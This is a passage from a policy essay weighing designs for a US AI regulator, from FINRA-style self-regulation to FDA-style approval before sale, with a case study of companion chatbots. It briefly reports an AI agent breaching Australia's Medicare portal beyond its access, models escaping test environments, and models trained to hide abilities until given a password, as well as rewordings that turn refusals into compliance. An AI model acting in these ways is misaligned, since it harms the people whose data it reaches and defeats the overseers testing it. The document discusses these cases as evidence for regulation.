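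Sunstein also suggests that the commission publish a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. The commission's emergency power would be stronger than that of the CPSC, which must ask a federal court to act against an imminent hazard. Sunstein's commission could issue the order itself, and the courts would probably review it afterwards. He takes no position on licensing or on whether AI companies should pay for the agency, saying of each, "This is not clear."

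Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, but after the Supreme Court's removal rulings he thinks it unlikely that Congress can make it so. The president might instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still matter. The CPSC's experience is discouraging, because President Trump fired three of its commissioners in 2025 while a statute still protected them. A president unwilling to accept a legal limit would have little reason to keep a voluntary promise.

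Without protection from removal, a five-member body also loses some of its advantage over a single director. If a new president can replace all five members at once, staggered terms provide little continuity, and AI companies could face the same reversals lenders have faced since 2017. Sunstein's point about deliberation would still hold.

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a more drastic plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would create a cabinet department for AI, pause the development of advanced AI, and ban systems far beyond human ability. The department would answer to the president, so it would avoid the constitutional problem by giving up independence altogether.

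### Whether existing agencies are enough

Tim O'Brien, who teaches public policy at the University of Washington, argued against any new digital agency in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?* (2022). He wrote that every industry now depends on digital technology, so there is no separate technology sector for an agency to regulate. Amazon alone works in retail, logistics, health care, banking and film, and each of those businesses already has regulators. In his view, the government lacks technical skill, and Congress should fund more of it in the agencies that know each industry. He argued that a new agency would take up the existing agencies' time with coordination.

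O'Brien's main example is the National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The investigators studied the driving software as well as the road and the car's safety driver. They found that the software could not correctly recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. He asks what a digital agency would have done better or faster.

This argument is a good one for AI that has a single, well-defined use. When a lender uses machine learning to choose its borrowers, an examiner who understands lending is probably more useful than a general expert on AI. The CFPB was dealing with such a lender, Upstart, in 2017. But oversight of the AI can be no better than oversight of the industry. The CFPB has since closed most of its ongoing examinations, and training its staff in the technology would not reopen them.

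The crash inquiry also shows what a capable existing agency may be unable to do. The safety board investigates accidents, and its experts found the flaw only after somebody had died. The board makes recommendations to another agency, which decides whether to act.

O'Brien wrote three months before the release of ChatGPT, and general-purpose models have made his position harder to defend. The same model can answer medical questions, write software and help a bank deal with customers. A dangerous flaw in the model may appear in all of those settings, and no industry regulator is responsible for the model itself. Public Citizen argues on these grounds that the threats reach beyond any existing agency. The agency it proposes would complement existing ones such as the FDA, which would keep their powers. It would need at least 2,500 employees, about 50% more than the CFPB had in early 2025.

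Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, similarly writes that existing government systems are not suited to detecting risks such as a model escaping its test environment, or to judging the developers' safeguards. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the paper abstract in which he writes this.

Warren complained that each credit regulator lacked either the motive or the authority to act. More expertise would help existing agencies, as O'Brien says, but it would not give them either one. Before deciding that those agencies are enough, Congress would have to ask whether any agency's main job is to oversee general-purpose models.

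### The self-regulatory plan

A second group of critics accepts that AI needs a dedicated overseer but doubts that a government agency should fill that role. They favor a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

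Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that he proposed the idea in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that under his version, developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of offering a model in the United States. The plan would thus bring back review before release, a power the CFPB never had, and give it to an industry body.

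The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. AI companies had complained that federal oversight was improvised. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use or exactly what the SEC would do.

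Supporters make a serious case. Frontier AI changes faster than ordinary federal rulemaking, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out, and most of the people able to test the models work in industry. An article in Lawfare adds that regulation has to solve a collective action problem. A developer that slows down for safety may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Bar-Gill and Warren's argument about hidden fees describes a similar problem. In both cases, a rule that binds every company keeps the careful ones from being put at a disadvantage.

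An obvious worry is that a regulator funded by the industry it oversees will have a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding with the practice of letting issuers of securities pay for their own credit ratings, which damaged public trust during the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit the conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but they can have conflicts of their own. The article recommends that no money from AI companies go toward defining what counts as safe, although the companies could pay for shared testing tools. Government agencies can have the same conflict, as the OCC's dependence on bank fees showed.

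The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that by late August officials had circulated a draft order for the planned self-regulatory organization, but the order had not moved forward.

### Gadinis and Steele

In the Fortune article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objected to any version run by the government. He argued that after the Supreme Court's June ruling, every federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, including the one in the Treasury plan, which he described as reporting to a Treasury official and not to the SEC. In his view, AI companies already have much of what oversight requires. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for instance, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But no independent party checks that the companies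 follow their own procedures, so he wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to check that companies follow it.

His model is accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it remained a club of those bodies. The SEC then refused to recognize its standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced the committee. They gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

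The history offers hope that a standards board can be independent, but less hope that it can work without government. According to Gadinis, the club reformed because a public regulator withheld something the club wanted. Companies also submit to audits partly because securities law requires audited accounts. An AI standards board would need some similar source of pressure, and that pressure would come from the officials Gadinis does not trust.

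Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary for financial institutions, replied to advocates of self-regulation the following week for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he accepted that a self-regulatory organization could play a narrow role, but only within a wider system of public oversight. He also warned against locking in arrangements that favor a few established companies and their investors. This could happen if the largest developers write the standards, because they could choose tests that only large developers can afford.

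The history of FINRA and its predecessors supports Steele's view of how such bodies last. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how authority gradually moved from the private regulators to the SEC, which increasingly determined their rules and reviewed their decisions. Cato considers some of this justified, since the private regulators can fine firms or shut them out of the market. But closer supervision by an agency reduces the private body's speed advantage and makes it more dependent on officials the president can probably dismiss.

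Financial crises do not settle the argument in Steele's favor, however. Credit ratings failed before 2008, but so did the Federal Reserve, a public body that was slow to use its power over abusive mortgages. Steele's system needs public authority, and someone still has to make sure that authority is used.

### The September accord

The administration took a weaker course on September 29, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The signatories said it might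 make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord includes the auditors Gadinis asked for, but not the common standard. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed, even if the company designed them to be undemanding.

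By early December, there was no public sign that the White House had revived the draft order for a self-regulatory organization. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits on AI in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

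## Whether AI products should need approval before sale

In her 2007 essay, Warren asked for something close to approval before sale, but Congress left that requirement out when it created the CFPB. In the years between, people argued about whether such a rule could work for credit, and most of their points came up again when people proposed the rule for AI. In May 2009 the Tobin Project, a non-partisan research organization, published five responses by Porter and colleagues to Warren's plan. Three of them disagreed about when a regulator should step in.

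### The 2009 argument over credit

Katherine Porter agreed with Warren that one agency should protect borrowers, but thought Warren should have modeled it on the FDA, because a loan, like a drug, may help one person and ruin another. Under Porter's proposal, lenders would run trials of new products and give the results to the regulator, which would recommend who should borrow and for how long. Card companies already did part of this work by collecting detailed data on how customers used their cards.

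Porter took two more ideas from medicine. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a condition nobody tested it on. Similarly, a payday loan may be a sensible way to pay a plumber to fix a burst pipe but a bad way to pay for gambling. Porter suggested that lenders who "prescribe" unsuitable loans could lose the right to collect them. For products that help some people and badly hurt others, she wanted an equivalent of the FDA's strongest warning, the "black box", to tell borrowers how often such loans end in default or foreclosure.

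Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explained that companies would produce good evidence for a regulator that could keep their products off the market, because they could earn money only by satisfying it. Carpenter wanted this veto for some financial products, combined with limited roll-outs. A lender might sell a new mortgage only in Atlanta, Providence and Spokane, or only up to a total of $10 billion, and run experiments during the trial. The regulator would then expand the market, shrink it or keep the trial going, depending on the results.

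Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution who later welcomed Sunstein's AI commission in a comment, thought regulation after sale should be the default. He doubted that a trial on a sample of borrowers could show what would happen once a whole population used a product. He also expected regulators to reject too many products, because the public blames them for harm they fail to prevent but rarely notices when a useful product never appears. He wrote that states' advance approval of insurance contracts had slowed innovation and raised costs for business customers.

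Subprime mortgages make a good test of these positions. Porter believed trials would probably have revealed the high foreclosure rate on adjustable-rate loans. But Litan pointed out that borrowers could refinance as long as house prices kept rising. A trial during the boom might therefore have found few foreclosures, in which case the regulator would have approved the loans. Carpenter's roll-out could have caught the problem only if the regulator had kept monitoring the loans and kept the power to shrink the market when house prices fell.

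Carpenter answered the worry that approval would slow innovation by arguing that the drug industry had its most productive years after Congress gave the FDA a veto over new drugs in 1938. This shows that an industry can thrive under an approval requirement, but not how many drugs companies would have developed without one.

### The FDA as a model for AI

Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) made an early, detailed case for requiring approval of AI products before sale. It proposed an agency that could keep the most complex and dangerous algorithms off the market while leaving the vast majority alone. The agency could also approve a product for limited use, such as driving software for highways only, and penalize anyone who used it outside those limits.

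Unlike most other AI proposals, Tutt's drew directly on Bar-Gill and Warren's 2008 article. He applied their argument about scattered agencies to AI and adopted their three critical elements, but he also included extensive testing before sale, which they had left optional. He praised the CFPB's structure, with a single director protected from removal without cause, as a good compromise between speed and independence. The Supreme Court struck down that protection three years later.

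His main evidence is the history of the FDA. In 1937 a company sold a medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, without testing whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the next year Congress required new drugs to be reviewed before sale. But the law still let doctors give an unapproved drug to any number of patients if they called it an experiment. The American manufacturer of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, distributed tens of thousands of doses this way before it applied for approval. An AI law would need to prevent this, or a company could release an unapproved model to millions of people by calling it a preview.

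Tutt suggested that a self-driving system should have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it causes fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate for ordinary cars in 2012. The amount of evidence this takes is easy to work out. If a harm occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

n ≈ 3 / p

or about 265 million miles without a single fatal accident. A company could hardly drive that far without putting many cars on public roads, so even a strict approval rule would end up relying on something like Carpenter's roll-out.

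Tutt's way of choosing what to regulate is also out of date. He proposed sorting algorithms into five types, from fixed sets of instructions to systems that can improve themselves. The middle type is "black box" systems, which are difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Every large language model now ranks at least that high, even one that only suggests recipes, so a regulator would have to choose systems by their use or by whether they have dangerous abilities.

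In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the effects of AI on society, published a study of what the FDA could teach AI regulators. It found that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the manufacturer needs its approval, and much less afterwards. Requiring approval also makes the company prove its product is safe, instead of leaving journalists and outside researchers to find the harm. The FDA also checks whether a drug works, while AI companies' own safety tests usually cover only dangers, on terms the companies choose.

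The same study found that approval before sale suits general-purpose models poorly, because judging whether a product is safe and effective requires knowing its purpose, and such a model has thousands. The AI Now Institute also warned about regulatory capture, citing an estimate that applicants' fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the fees and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. This arrangement puts pressure on the agency to approve products, the opposite of the bias Litan predicted. A real agency would probably face both pressures, and it is hard to say in advance which would be stronger.

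The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for advice on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). One option is to require evidence that some devices can competently perform their intended clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The agency proposed ranking risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported that approach but warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Medicine is the easier case for approval because each device has a stated task and doctors know what a good result looks like.

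### What tests before release can show

A more basic objection is that no test of an AI model can reliably predict how it will behave later. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared AI tests with crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so they can infer that a car that survives one at 100 km/h should survive one at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so passing one test gives little assurance that a model will pass the next.

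They showed this with 160 dangerous requests from a standard safety benchmark. They reworded the instructions around each request in 20 ways, without changing the request's content, and gave every version to 11 models, which produced 35,200 answers. Changes as small as capitalization sometimes turned a refusal into compliance. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the wordings, and for one by as much as 20. The models were small or medium-sized and are now well behind the best.

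Newer evidence indicates that the best models, too, are less dependable than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

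Random errors alone would produce much of that drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time. The compounding still matters because a companion chatbot may talk to the same person hundreds of times. Weaker models did far worse, with consistency ranging from 19 to 92 percent among a dozen representative models, and a company that runs its service on a cheap model may get one near the bottom. The exam is indirect evidence about safety, though, since 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

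*Beyond Benchmarks* requires more certainty than regulators get elsewhere. Doctors have used some drugs for decades without fully understanding how they work, and the FDA relies on trials in patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. The experiment also supports testing before sale, because it exposed dangerous answers by rewording questions, which any regulator could do. Such tests can more easily justify refusing approval than show that a model is safe.

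As an alternative, Stanovsky and colleagues proposed constant human oversight for high-risk uses and clear warnings for the rest. Human oversight works in a hospital, where a doctor can check each answer, but not for a companion chatbot, because people can't monitor millions of private conversations. A warning also seems too weak for a user in crisis.

### A companion chatbot under Warren's four functions

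Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Some advocates already describe chatbots in Warren's terms. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law endorsed by more than 70 organizations, treats chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for harm, as the maker of a charger is if it starts a fire. But a bankrupt company may be unable to pay the people it has harmed, which is a reason not to rely on lawsuits and penalties alone.

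Warren's commission would have set disclosure rules, collected data, reviewed new products and required changes to dangerous ones. For a chatbot, disclosure should cover what happens to users' conversations. In November 2026, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block Character.AI from selling users' chats. Few people who confide in a chatbot can foresee a bankruptcy court overseeing the sale of what they wrote, so the sale resembles a hidden term in a credit card contract. The regulator could ask a sample of users what they think they have agreed to, and reject any wording they misunderstand. It could also publish how often the chatbot gave dangerous answers in tests about suicide, though this would help parents more than distressed teenagers.

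Harm from chatbots is harder to measure than harm from loans, where a regulator can count foreclosures. A chatbot company's records could show how long people talk, how often they mention self-harm and how the chatbot replies, but someone must still decide which replies are harmful. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 experts judged simulated conversations on 18 measures. Pairs of experts gave the same rating between 44 and 73 percent of the time, depending on the measure. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A regulator that refused a product based on such ratings would have trouble defending the decision in court. It should start with the few outcomes that nearly everyone recognizes as harmful, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

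The review before sale could combine simulated conversations, including very long ones and some with a simulated child, with a limited roll-out to adults. A company can cheaply run millions of simulations, but they only show what the chatbot writes, not what a real person does next. A roll-out shows how real people respond, but it can be too small to detect rare harms. If the product contributes to the death of one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would miss this about nine times out of ten. By the formula above, a trial would need about 300,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and investigators would still have to work out whether the chatbot was to blame.

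Required changes could include age checks, a transfer to a human crisis line and limits on session length. Porter similarly compared limits on repeat borrowing to a pharmacist handing out only a few pills at a time. Rules about what a chatbot may say would be riskier, because the AI Now Institute expects companies to bring First Amendment challenges against anything that resembles content moderation. Recalling a companion chatbot is also harder than recalling a toaster, since users may be attached to the chatbot and take its sudden disappearance badly.

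Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change every few weeks after approval, and a companion service that rents its model from another developer may not control when. Requiring full approval for every update would delay all updates, including safety fixes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving advanced AI, proposes a compromise based on aircraft certification. The company would notify the regulator before retraining a model to fix a safety problem. The product could stay on sale while the regulator repeated a sample of the tests, with more tests for bigger changes. The regulator would also retest models that had not changed, because new software built around a model can make it more capable.

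A companion chatbot should probably need a new review when it gets a new underlying model, gets a longer memory or enters the teenage market. The conditions of approval would also have to bind any new owner. Character.AI announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

A dishonest company could get one model approved and sell another. Volkswagen did something like this, equipping 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. *Certified Safe* notes that developers can train a model to hide its abilities until it receives a password. The regulator would therefore need access to the model customers use and the right to test it without notice.

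### Harm to people who bought nothing

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

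The patients had not chosen the agent, so the problem goes beyond the hidden risks that Bar-Gill and Warren described. A buyer may understand a risk and still not pay to remove it if it falls on someone else. This is common in AI because, as the AI Now Institute points out, organizations often buy hiring or insurance systems to evaluate other people.

Product regulation can still protect bystanders. A lawnmower standard may protect a neighbor from a flying stone, and aircraft certification protects people on the ground. If OpenAI had been selling the agent, a product regulator could have required tests to check that it used only the access its user had given it, and could have ordered changes after the breach. Tests might have missed a rare failure, so a fast response would matter as much as approval before sale.

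A regulator modeled on the CPSC would need more powers for this. Its legal mandate would have to cover lost privacy and disrupted public services as well as physical injury. Companies would have to keep records of what their agents did and report serious incidents within days to the regulator and those affected. The regulator would also need the authority to suspend an agent immediately and an agreement to share information with foreign governments. An American agency with these powers could have told Australia in June, but only if OpenAI had noticed the breach and admitted it.

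### Models used only inside a company

Requiring approval before sale would not cover a model that a company never sells. FDA review begins when a company wants to market a drug, and the AI Now Institute asks whether building AI for internal use should count as entering the market. Counting it would make Walmart an AI company, but excluding it would let a developer use its most powerful model for its own research without approval. Requiring approval only before sale could even make this problem worse by giving the developer a reason to keep a model in-house for longer.

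Hospitals face a smaller version of this problem, because academic medical centers build AI for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for this AI instead of treating it as a commercial device or leaving it unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Patients and doctors may notice when something goes wrong in a hospital, but there may be nobody outside an AI developer who can see its internal research.

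*Certified Safe* would require developers to get permission earlier, before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Training on that scale needs large data centers, which are hard to hide. But *Certified Safe* counts secret internal use among the plan's hardest problems, because engineers could copy a finished model and start using it before anyone approved it. It also expects any computing threshold to become outdated. The AI Now Institute objects that the danger depends on where people use a system, which is hard to judge from size alone.

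To regulate internal models, an agency would need a register of them, the right to enter offices and data centers, and the power to demand documents and stop a model's use. It would also need informants. A Volkswagen employee, acting against his supervisors' instructions, was the first to tell regulators about the cheating software, and *Certified Safe* recommends legal protection and possibly rewards for AI workers who do the same. This kind of oversight is closer to a CFPB examiner's inspection of a lender's files than to product review.
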